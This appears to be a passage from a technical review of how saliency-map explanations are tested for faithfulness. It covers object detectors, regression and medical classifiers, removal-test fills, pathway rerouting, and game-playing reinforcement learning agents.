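A deletion test for detectors also has to specify which object it is following. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* gives the example of a workspace with two people and a robotic arm, where one person largely hides the other. After the test removes the pixels most important for the hidden person, the score for "human" stays high because the detector still finds the other person. A test that scores only the class therefore barely registers the loss of the hidden person.

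The paper writes the ordinary test as the area under the curve of this quantity at each step:

highest confidence among all boxes of the target class

Its alternative, D-Deletion, adds a condition:

highest confidence among boxes of the target class whose IoU with the target box is above a threshold γ

In the workspace, the box around the visible person no longer counts, so the score drops once the detector loses the target.

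The paper compared the two tests on pictures of a battery assembly table, which often show several identical batteries. The results table gives averages over all object types, and lower values are better.

| Method | Deletion | D-Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.084 |
| D-RISE | 0.245 | 0.034 |
| RISE | 0.286 | 0.147 |

LIME is best on ordinary deletion, but D-RISE is clearly best on D-Deletion. LIME and RISE make one map for all the batteries in a picture, while D-RISE makes a map for each battery. For individual batteries, D-RISE's score improves from 0.62 on ordinary deletion to 0.03 on D-Deletion. Its maps highlighted the right battery in both cases, but under ordinary deletion the other batteries kept the class score high. The dataset has only seven images, so the exact numbers mean little, but the reason for the reversal is clear.

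The problem can arise even without a second object. In another of the paper's datasets, each image contains at most one robotic gripper, yet LIME's score for grippers was 0.47 on ordinary deletion and 0.03 on D-Deletion. As the image lost pixels, the detector must have reported a gripper somewhere else or moved its box far from the original. Ordinary deletion counts both as successful detections.

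D-Deletion follows the right object, but it's a weak test of position because the IoU only determines whether a box counts. With a threshold of 0.5, a box that shrinks to 60% of its original width still counts in full if its confidence stays the same. A map could get an excellent D-Deletion score without showing anything about what determines the box's edges.

### A continuous number that isn't a place

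Even a clear gap between explanation scores for class labels and box edges could arise because box edges are predicted by regression, rather than because they describe location. Predicting how long a machine will last is a useful control because it is also regression but doesn't involve predicting a location.

In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of networks that predict a jet engine's remaining useful life (RUL), the number of operating cycles it has left. They used simulated engines from a standard NASA dataset. Each input was a grid of sensor readings over 30 cycles, and the networks predicted up to 125 remaining cycles. The researchers set each explanation's highest-ranked 20% of the grid to zero and measured how far the prediction moved. They also restored only that 20% to an empty grid and measured how far the prediction was from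 the original.

| Method | Change after deletion (higher is better) | Distance after insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 cycles | 11.7 cycles |
| Occlusion | 35.3 cycles | 10.7 cycles |
| Attention | 12.6 cycles | 39.1 cycles |

Occlusion is the sliding-patch method again, with each patch set to zero. It did about as well as Integrated Gradients, so predicting a continuous number doesn't by itself put gradient methods at a disadvantage.

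The result was different on harder data, where engines ran under six operating conditions instead of one. Deleting the cells that occlusion ranked highest moved the prediction by 61 cycles in one dataset and 52 in another, compared with 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients. The gradient method did about a third worse than the perturbation method, even though the predicted number has nothing to do with location. So if a gradient method trails a perturbation method by a similar amount on box edges, location may not be the reason.

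Part of occlusion's lead may come from the test, since occlusion and the test both set cells to zero. Nguyen and colleagues used only 20 engines and one trained network for each of the harder datasets.

The poor result for attention doesn't contradict EIVE's strong results on detectors. Nguyen and colleagues tested attention on a different network from the other two methods, and their attention map could pick out a moment but not a sensor. In a DETR-type detector, each query has its own attention map, which can pick out places in the image. "Attention" covers such different mechanisms that a result in one setting doesn't predict the result in the other.

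They also checked how much the maps change when the network is retrained. Adding a little noise to the sensor readings hardly changed the ranking of the cells (rank correlation about 0.98), but between two separately trained copies the correlation was only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. If detectors vary as much, some of the changes in rank between class and position might disappear or reverse after retraining.

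This control has no class label to compare with the continuous number, and jet engine sensor data differ greatly from photographs. A closer control would be a detector with one extra output, such as an estimate of each person's age. Researchers could explain the class, a box edge and the age for the same people, using the same masks and normalisation. If the edge and the age both scored worse than the class by a similar amount, regression would be the likely cause. If only the edge scored worse, on both insertion and deletion, that would be good evidence that location itself is hard to explain.

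## What overlap with the object and removal tests do not show

Researchers usually judge saliency maps by their overlap with the object or by removal tests such as insertion and deletion. A map can score well on either and still misrepresent how the model works.

Overlap scores can mislead when a model relies on context, as with the car and the road. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a model infers from the batter and the glove that a photo contains a baseball bat. A map that marked only the bat would get a perfect score even though the model didn't use the bat, and a faithful map would score zero.

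A faithful map can also cover just part of the object. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, show a map that highlights an aeroplane's wings and neglects its body. The wings may be enough for the classifier to identify the plane, so the map could correctly show what the classifier used and still outline the plane poorly. Grad-CAM and LIME maps for the same classifier often had an IoU below 0.4 with each other, so they can't both have been good outlines.

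Different overlap scores can rank the same methods differently. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) tested their own relative of Grad-CAM on photos in which the annotated boxes covered 44% of the image on average. The hottest point of its map fell inside the box 95% of the time, the most of any method, but the map's IoU with the box was only 26%. Grad-CAM++ had fewer hits (88%) but a much higher IoU (43%), because a broad map covers more of a large box than a concentrated map does.

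### Tests with a known answer

Rao and colleagues avoided this problem with a test called DiFull, in which some regions of the image cannot affect the output. They tiled four photos into a two-by-two grid, but had the network process each photo separately, with its own final classification step. The class score for the top-left photo therefore can't depend on the other three, so any importance a map gives them is an error. The bottom-right photo shows the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class.

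Grad-CAM marked both photos of the repeated class because it averages gradients across positions and so loses their locations, which is also why it marks every dog in a picture. Most related methods also marked both photos, but LayerCAM, which skips the averaging, did not. Methods that take gradients back to the pixels put nearly all their importance on the relevant photo. The design guarantees this, since the gradient for a disconnected photo is zero. Occlusion also did well. RISE did poorly because it assigns importance to a disconnected photo whenever a random mask shows it together with the relevant one, as with the grass in the earlier example with eight masks.

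A low overlap score is harder to interpret in an ordinary grid, where every photo can influence every score. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two species of dog in which the score for one species also responded to the other dog. Heat on the second dog lowers the overlap score, but it may be correct. DiFull removes this doubt, but it checks only whether the heat is on a photo that could have influenced the score. A map that covered the whole top-left photo evenly, including the sky, would get a perfect score.

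Kim and colleagues control what the network learns. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They train a network on labels that follow a chosen rule, then check on new images that it has learnt the rule. A simple rule is to answer 1 whenever the large box is present. One of the complex rules has two parts:

- If the small box is present, answer 1 if the large box is there too, and 0 if it isn't.
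- If the small box is absent, answer 1 for B and 0 for A.

When an image contains a B and the large box but no small box, the map should mark the letter and ignore the large box. (The answer also depends on the absence of the small box, which a heat map has no way to show.)

Kim and colleagues tested ten leading methods on seven rules. They counted a map as successful if more than half of its importance lay on the relevant objects. With the two simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but they did worse when an irrelevant object was present. With the five complex rules, the average share on relevant objects was mostly below half. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods, marked essentially every object under every rule, so its maps could not reveal which rule the network was following. Results were worse still when photos of baseball stadiums replaced the black background.

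The SMERF networks were classifiers, but the result suggests another possible reason why explanations of boxes might be less faithful than explanations of classes. Boxes may depend on combinations of regions, as the surfboard's does. If that is the reason, explanations of a class that depended on similar combinations might be just as unfaithful.

### Naming a tumour without looking at it

A radiologist's outline of a tumour on a medical scan doesn't show what a network uses to identify the tumour. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) classified tumours by type with high accuracy using no information about the tumours themselves. They suggest that the clue came from how radiologists chose which slice of each brain to include.

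*Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) tested this dependence by hiding tumours in images derived from figshare, which hosts the same dataset. Replacing each tumour with the median brightness of the head lowered one classifier's accuracy only from 85.6% to 83.0%. The classifier may have relied on the tumour more than this suggests, because a flat patch can still reveal the tumour's size and position. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that insertion and deletion tests can also leak information through the shape of the removed region. To reduce this leak, it also uses ROAD, a test that fills the region with estimates of the missing pixels.

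In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues used the dataset that Wallis and Buvat had criticised to study a training technique that improves overlap. The technique rewards a network if its Grad-CAM map flips or crops in the same way as the scan. It doesn't use the tumour outlines. They trained networks to distinguish three types of tumour, with and without this reward, and averaged the results over five ways of dividing up the 233 patients.

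| | Ordinary training | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing-game hits | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap measures improved for all three types of tumour, but the removal tests gave mixed results. Insertion got better, deletion got worse, and the test that removes whole regions didn't change. The differences in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between the five divisions of patients. For meningiomas, one of the three types, deletion got better and insertion got worse. These results show that overlap can rise by a third or more without a consistent improvement on removal tests. Akter and colleagues used one network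 design, one explanation method and one random seed, so their results don't rule out that the technique makes maps more faithful in other settings.

The most striking result was for pituitary tumours, which both networks identified with more than 94% accuracy. The hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour in only 7.1% of scans after ordinary training and 12.7% after training with the reward. Given the bias in the dataset, the networks may have used something other than the tumour to identify them.

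However, the maps may have been too coarse. In a different collection of brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, which is less than one cell of an 8 by 8 map. When they added a 30 by 30 layer to their method, without changing the network, hits on these tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. Akter and colleagues' maps should be 12 by 12, given their image size and network, so a tumour of that size would cover about two cells.

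Resolution can't fully explain the differences in overlap in the second collection. Gliomas and meningiomas covered similar numbers of cells (2.5 and 3.0), but the share of heat inside the tumour was typically 1.7 times the share expected by chance for gliomas and 4.2 times for meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that gliomas have blurred margins and swelling around them, and a classifier may use signs outside the outline. If so, the overlap is lower for gliomas partly because the map correctly shows what the classifier used. They didn't test this by altering the swelling.

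The removal scores for pituitary tumours are hard to interpret too. After ordinary training, these tumours had by far the best deletion score of the three types (0.07) and by far the worst insertion score (0.43). The most likely reason is that the network stops classifying a scan as pituitary as soon as any part of the scan is missing. Both scores would then reflect how the network responds to damaged scans more than the quality of the maps.

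### When a better model makes explanations look more faithful

A removal score can depend strongly on the output it starts from, as a study of heart traces shows. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (November 2026) trained two copies of a network to flag heartbeats at risk of a dangerous rhythm. One saw ordinary black traces. The other saw the same traces with colour under the QT interval, the part of the beat in which the heart's main chambers activate and recover. The colours reflected a standard measure of risk. They then tested both networks on traces from people with epilepsy, which neither network had seen.

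Colour seemed to improve the explanations on all three measures. At the first visit, maps for the coloured traces overlapped more with the QT region for seven of the eight explanation methods and were more stable under small changes to the input for all eight. The researchers measured faithfulness by how far the predicted risk fell when they hid the regions marked as important, and it also rose for every method. For occlusion, median faithfulness rose from −0.63 to 0.82.

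But the network given colour had flagged 85 of the 125 at-risk beats, while the other had flagged only 23. If a network already gives a beat a low risk score, hiding part of the trace can't lower that score much. Even within the network given colour, the median faithfulness of one gradient method was 0.70 on the beats the network flagged and −0.09 on those it missed.

Hutchinson and colleagues therefore looked only at the 20 beats that both networks had classified correctly. The gains in overlap and stability persisted for six of seven methods. The gain in faithfulness disappeared, which means it had come largely from better detection. For three methods (Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and GradientShap), the black traces now had the more faithful maps.

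Twenty beats is a small sample. The colour also fills the same region that the overlap test counts as correct, so a method that responds to strong colour would score higher on overlap regardless of what the network used.

The three measures also came apart within the network that saw colour. These are medians for three of the methods at the first visit:

| Method | Overlap | Stability | Faithfulness |
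|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Grad-CAM's maps hardly changed when the input changed, and they lay mostly in the right region, but hiding the areas they marked made almost no difference to the prediction. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which is poorly suited to thin lines.

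Comparisons between class maps and box maps need the same precaution. If a detector is confident about its classes but draws mediocre boxes, the class maps may look more faithful because the class scores start higher and can drop more. Testing only detections with the correct class and a good box, as Xiang and colleagues did, removes some of this advantage.

### Different fills have different winners

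Removal tests also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds even for a model that just multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, one feature has a value of 10 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 1 and a weight of 5. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 10 and setting the second to zero changes it by 5, so the first matters more. But adding 0.5 of noise to the first changes the output by 0.5 and adding it to the second changes it by 2.5, so the second matters more.

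Picard and colleagues prove that, for such models, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion give the best possible deletion score when removed pixels are set to zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when the pixels are replaced with uniform noise. Neither group is more faithful in general, because which pixels matter most depends on what replaces them.

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier. The choice of fill changed the deletion ranking a great deal and the insertion ranking much less. However, 80% of the classifier's insertion score came from images very unlike its training data, because the test starts from an image that is all fill. They argue that insertion favours whichever method gets the model away from these unnatural images fastest, and that this is why the fill matters less. If so, the stability of the insertion ranking is a weak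 reason to prefer that test.

### Reaching the right answer by another route

Because an insertion test checks only the output, a map can score well by making the network reach the right answer in a way it never used on the original photo. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. They demonstrated it with a method that optimises the insertion score directly:

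1. Find a mask that keeps about 10% of the photo and makes the class score as high as possible.
2. Extend the mask to about 30%, then 50%, 70% and 90%, without removing anything already included.
3. Average the five masks to get a saliency map.

This method got the highest insertion scores of any they tested, but its maps were scattered fragments. To find out how the network was reaching its answers, they identified the channels in a late layer that supported the original prediction. They repeatedly switched off the channel whose removal lowered the prediction's probability most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. If the pixels a map highlights act through the channels that supported the original prediction, the map's score should drop sharply.

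The optimised maps kept 79% of their insertion score in one network and 82% in another, while the other methods kept between 36% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method, so the drop depended on which channels were switched off.

In a second check, Zhang and McMillan used the method on an all-black image to search for a mask that would make the network predict a particular class. The method found one for 93% to 100% of the classes, depending on the network, although the image contained nothing to reveal. The mask blends the image with a fill colour, so its own shape can form a pattern that the network recognises.

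Their remedy, ClipGrad, restricts the search for masks. During optimisation, it blocks any step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original photo. A looser version blocks only steps that would raise the activation of units that were inactive on the original. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion score surviving | Success from a black image |
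|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, no restriction | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% | 97.1% |
| Optimised, looser ClipGrad | 0.626 | 0.093 | 46% | 0.1% |
| Optimised, strict ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% | 0.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% | not tested |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% | not tested |

The unrestricted method has the worst deletion score in the table, so reporting both insertion and deletion scores would have given some warning. With ClipGrad, the method loses much of its lead on insertion but improves on every other measure.

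Neither of the new checks is enough alone. On another network, VGG16, a third version of ClipGrad looked normal on the channel test, keeping 42% of its score, but it still produced the requested class from a black image 95% of the time. On a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan switched off image patches instead of channels. This version of the channel test failed to separate the unrestricted method from two ordinary ones, but the black-image check still worked.

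These experiments covered only classifiers that give each image a single label. Search methods for detectors, such as VX-CODE, also choose regions that restore the output quickly, so they could in principle reroute too. They are less able to, because they reveal whole patches of the photo and can't create fine patterns with partly transparent masks.

### The same tests on names and places

When a map explains a class score, low overlap with the object is a good reason to check whether the model uses context, the map is too coarse or the method is wrong. Low overlap is a much weaker sign of a problem when the map explains a box edge, because the evidence for an edge often lies outside the object, as with the tap that helped a detector place a sink.

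*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) offers a more informative test for segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to each class. The test hides the highest-ranked pixels inside the target region and measures how far the target's score falls, then does the same with the highest-ranked pixels outside. The paper treats a large effect from outside as a fault, but if the model uses context, a faithful map should produce that effect, so the two numbers are best read separately. For a box, the same split could show how much an edge's position depends on the surroundings.

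Tests with a known answer are easier to adapt to location. Bin Zaqy and Bent's two-part images already work like DiFull, but for directions. For boxes, a researcher could run a detector separately on two photos, place the photos side by side, and make a heatmap for the left edge of one dog's box. Any heat on the other photo would be an error. As with class scores, failing such a test would be stronger evidence against a map than passing would be in its favor.

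Deleting a region can show that an object's class score depends on that region, given the particular fill that replaces it, and inserting a region can show that it is enough to restore the score. When scored by IoU, the same tests support the same claims about the predicted box as a whole, but not about any one of its edges.

A rerouting check for boxes would also need its own set of channels, chosen because switching them off moves the box. These could differ from the channels that support the class, since detectors seem to rely on texture for the class and on boundaries for the box. Without such a check, a high insertion score for a box shows that the visible patches are enough to restore it, but is much weaker evidence that the detector used them in the same way to place the original box.

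## Game-playing agents that see objects

A game-playing agent takes the screen as input and outputs a button press, not object names or bounding boxes. "What" and "where" therefore describe the objects on the screen. For example, a shape is a ghost, and it is two squares to the right. Pressing "left" does move a character somewhere, but the agent selects it from a short list of buttons, much as a classifier selects "dog" from a list of labels. Studies of these agents can show whether explanations are better at revealing a dependence on an object's type or on its position. This is related to the question of how well explanations work for identity and location outputs, but it provides only indirect evidence.

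A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a game. Its policy is the rule that turns what it sees into an action. A value is its estimate of the total reward still to come, and an action value (or Q-value) is that estimate assuming it takes a particular action next. Most of the agents below play Atari games from raw pixels. An object-centric agent instead receives a set of objects, each with properties such as type, position and velocity.

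### Hiding an object, changing its type and moving it

Object saliency is a perturbation method that hides whole objects instead of patches. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) describe it in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. A program finds the objects by matching the screen against small template pictures, masks one object, and compares the action values with and without the mask.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a ghost on its right. The table shows invented action values for the agent after each of three changes to the ghost.

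| Change to the ghost | Value of going left | Value of going right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Hide it | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Turn it into a fruit | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Move it to the left side | 2 | 6 | −4 |

The agent goes left because of the ghost. But if object saliency is computed only from the value of the chosen action, the ghost's importance is zero, because masking the ghost leaves that value at 6. If saliency is computed from the gap between the two actions' values, the ghost's importance is 4. In both cases, masking removes the ghost's type and position together, so a single number measures their combined effect.

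An agent's behavior can easily depend on where an object is but not on what it is, or the reverse. If a crate blocks the corridor, turning it into a boulder may make no difference to the agent, while moving it lets the agent through. An explanation method has to change one property at a time to show which one matters.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) used saliency maps to show how much an agent's decisions depended on properties of objects, such as their type. The researchers built a simple game in which the agent has to attack one of four quadrants of a map containing tanks, forts and cities. The agent's input was a stack of seven 40 by 40 grids that recorded what was where. To turn a friend into an enemy, the researchers moved its pixels from one layer of the stack to another and measured how much the action values changed. They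 also removed tanks, switched objects between big and small and between city and fort, and changed an object's health by 30%. None of these changes moved an object across the map, so the saliency maps couldn't show whether a decision depended on where a fort stood.

The maps also can't show which property mattered most overall, because Anderson and colleagues divided each map by the largest value they found for that property and type of reward. If switching sides mattered ten times as much as changing size, both kinds of map would still have a maximum of 1.

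The researchers mainly wanted to know whether explanations help people. Among 124 participants without AI training, those who saw saliency maps described the agent's reasoning somewhat better than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.086). This result provides little evidence about whether the maps are faithful.

### Testing stories about saliency maps

Researchers have often used saliency maps to make claims about what an agent is doing. Atrey and colleagues found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three hypotheses of their own, using versions of Atari games whose state they could alter. This way, the agent always saw a normal picture of a possible situation instead of one with a grey patch in it.

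The first hypothesis came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Good players dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball through it to the space behind. A saliency map for one agent was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learnt to aim at tunnels. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and in another test moved the ball and paddle as well. The map no longer showed the same pattern around the tunnel, so the original brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

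The other two hypotheses came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as bright in the saliency maps as the player's character, so the agent may have used it to guide its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected over time, typically because it died early. The score's saliency stayed close to its usual pattern over time, and its small deviations were only weakly correlated with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

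In an ordinary episode, the five enemies showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance from the player, although nearer enemies had seemed brighter. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness (correlations between −0.06 and 0.04).

These experiments are clearer evidence against the stories than against the maps. Altering the score changed the agent's behaviour, so the maps marked it correctly, but they didn't show which alterations would do harm. In Breakout, the agent may treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right. If it does, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues measured how saliency changed when they moved the bricks and the enemies, but didn't compare this with how the agent's choices changed. Their results therefore can't distinguish a map that missed a real dependence on position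 from one that correctly showed there was none.

### Is the situation good, or is the action good?

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) was the first benchmark of faithfulness for game-playing agents. It tested five perturbation methods on deep Q-networks (DQNs) trained to play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. A DQN outputs one action value per button.

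An action value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is compared with the alternatives. If the values of left, right and waiting are 50, 49 and 48, most of each number reflects the situation, and only the small differences affect the choice. Huber and colleagues therefore ran two versions of the insertion test, one following the action value and the other following the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the situation's general value. They also tried filling the hidden pixels with black and with random noise.

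The results for Pac-Man include a baseline of maps with random importances. Higher values are better, but they can be compared only within a column because the columns use different scales.

| Method | Action value, black | Advantage, black | Action value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
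| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With a black fill, occlusion with a black patch was best for the action value. SARFA, which was designed for agents and looks for effects specific to the chosen action, was best for the advantage. None of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues looked at marked the in-game score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. That makes sense, since the score can help an agent predict future points without helping it choose between left and right.

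With noise as the fill, both methods did worse than the random map. When Huber and colleagues changed the fill used by the methods themselves, occlusion again did best on the action value in three of the four games. SARFA did best on the advantage in two games and was a close second in a third. With this change, though, occlusion and SARFA fell to roughly the level of the random maps in the tests with a black fill. Breakout was an exception throughout, as LIME did best there on most measures.

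So the best explanation method differed between the two quantities, even though both came from the same output and neither was a location. If the ranking of methods also changes between a class score and a box edge, that is therefore weak evidence that location is the cause.

Huber and colleagues also found a fault in an older method, which blurs small circles of the screen and adds up the resulting changes in all the network's outputs. Its maps changed little when they randomised the network's final layer. Since that layer determines the action, a faithful map should have changed a lot. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's output largely fixed the problem.

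### How much importance falls on objects

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compares four explanation methods on agents trained to play three variants of Pong, with 50 agents per variant. For each agent, it adds up the importance of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or a paddle, to give a profile. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output back through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed, put the most importance on objects. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a blurring method each put more than 60% of the importance on the background.

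Beylier and colleagues took this as a reason to use LRP as their main method. But the score only measures overlap with objects, and an agent may really use the background. The blank space between the ball and the paddle, for example, could matter because a ball there would change the right move. Huber and colleagues also note that, in earlier tests, some methods in LRP's family produced maps that hardly depended on what the network had learnt. Such a map could still overlap well with the objects. The four methods didn't explain quite the same thing either. All were applied to the network's last hidden layer, but only LRP weighted each unit by its contribution to the output.

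The interventions by Beylier and colleagues are better evidence. In Breakout, DQN and its variant QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of the importance on the bricks, while A2C and PPO had about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their score at some points in training, while A2C and PPO were hardly affected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall made no measurable difference to any agent. In this case, the profiles correctly indicated which agents a change in appearance would hurt. The study doesn't report moving the bricks, so it doesn't show whether the profiles would also have predicted the effect of a change in position.

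In another experiment, a simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The buttons never moved, so the agent could find them by sensing its joints, without looking. Beylier and colleagues trained a second group of agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 cm. In these agents' profiles, the sight of the buttons was significantly more important, as expected if the agents needed to see where the buttons were. A repeat of the comparison with plain gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not conclusive.

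This is the closest the study comes to testing position, but it compares separately trained agents. The second group also never mastered the task, averaging −4.5 compared with the first group's 76.4, so some of the difference in the profiles could come from poor play.

### Recolouring players and moving shields

Researchers can also find out what an agent depends on without a saliency map, by changing the game and seeing how the score changes. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues trained agents with the same learning algorithm (PPO) on six versions of the input, then tested them on altered games without further training (*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, 2025).

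- **Pixels:** the ordinary screen, shrunk and in shades of grey.
- **Object masks:** the same, with everything except the objects blacked out.
- **Binary masks:** a plain white rectangle for each object.
- **Class masks:** a rectangle whose shade shows the object's type.
- **Planes:** a separate picture of rectangles for each type.
- **Property list:** no picture, only numbers such as position and size.

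The table shows the average scores before and after three changes. In Boxing, the researchers gave the two boxers new colours. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's protective shields three pixels to the right. In Pong, they made the opponent's paddle stand still while the ball was heading towards the agent. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Input | Boxing, recoloured | Space Invaders, shields moved | Pong, opponent still |
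|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96 → −2 | 543 → 579 | 21 → −4 |
| Object masks | 97 → 77 | 906 → 484 | 21 → 20 |
| Binary masks | 99 → 96 | 912 → 705 | 21 → 11 |
| Class masks | 97 → 97 | 802 → 318 | 21 → 8 |
| Planes | 99 → 99 | 988 → 798 | 21 → 12 |
| Property list | 100 → 100 | 378 → 398 | 21 → −21 |

Changing the colours ruined the pixel agent's play in Boxing, but agents given object types or properties still played well. This is partly by design, because a class mask looks the same whatever colour the boxers are, as long as the program that finds the objects still labels both correctly. These agents never saw colour, so the result doesn't show that they learnt to ignore it. The agent given binary masks still scored 99, which is more surprising because those masks don't show which boxer is which. In Boxing, the positions, sizes and movements of the rectangles therefore contain enough information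 to play well.

In Space Invaders, the pattern is nearly the opposite. Moving the shields by three pixels didn't hurt the pixel agent, but the class-mask agent lost 60% of its score. Moving them by one pixel gave erratic results, including a doubled score for the planes agent, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, an agent that copes with a change in appearance can do much worse when something moves.

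The effect of recolouring also depends on the colours used. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks in Breakout red, a DQN's score rose from 177 to 277, whereas Beylier and colleagues' DQNs failed when the bricks changed colour. Breakout already has some red bricks, so the all-red version may have been the milder change.

The Pong result shows what a saliency map can leave out. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) recount an earlier finding that maps for a pixel agent mark the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from sensible play. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, however, and the agent had learnt to read the ball's height from the paddle, so it misses when the paddle stops following the ball. The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but it couldn't show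 that the agent was using the paddle's height as a substitute for the ball's. The agent with the property list seems to have learnt the same shortcut, since it lost every point when the opponent's paddle stood still and nearly every point when the researchers hid it.

### Shifting the scene and shuffling the list

A position can be absolute (a place on the screen) or relative to another object. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that receive one or the other. For the relative version, they subtract the position of a chosen "anchor", usually the player's character, from the position of every object. Their example is Asterix, a game in which the player collects things like cauldrons. If the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), the cauldron's relative position is (0, 5). With the player at (3, 4) and the cauldron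 at (3, 9), it is (0, 5) again. Shifting the whole scene by any amount b makes no difference, because b cancels:

(p_object + b) − (p_player + b) = p_object − p_player

They tested this by shifting everything on the screen together. They separately shuffled the order in which the agent received the objects, without changing the scene. The agents used either a transformer, which here treats the objects as an unordered set, or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network that reads them as one long row of numbers. The table shows how much of their performance the agents lost.

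| Agent | Scene shifted | Object list shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | not applicable |
| MLP, absolute positions | 44% | 85–93% |
| MLP, relative positions | 5% | 85–93% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 50% | about 0% |
| Transformer, relative positions | about 1% | about 0% |

The near-zero losses follow from the design, because an agent with relative positions receives exactly the same input after a shift. Derstroff and colleagues attribute the remaining 1% to 5% to chance in the evaluation. The losses were larger for agents with absolute positions because they had learnt responses tied to particular places on the screen, although the game did not require this. The MLPs had learnt to identify each object by its place in the list, so after shuffling they might mistake the ball's numbers for the paddle's.

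When positions are given relative to the player, the player's own position is always (0, 0), so any method that multiplies a gradient by the input gives it an importance of exactly zero. Yet moving the player changes the relative position of everything else, and may matter more than moving any other object. The zero is correct for that input entry, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the agent ignores its own character's position.

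The shuffling result is a reason for caution about slots. Some networks learn on their own to divide a picture into objects and store a description of each one in a slot, which is a list of numbers. A causal score for a slot is meant to show how strongly that object influences the agent's decision. One way to compute the score is to blank out the slot and measure how the action values change. This is object saliency applied inside the network, and it also removes the object's type and position together. If the agent instead learns the scores as part of its own computation, they are like attention weights and need a separate test before anyone treats them as measures of causal influence.

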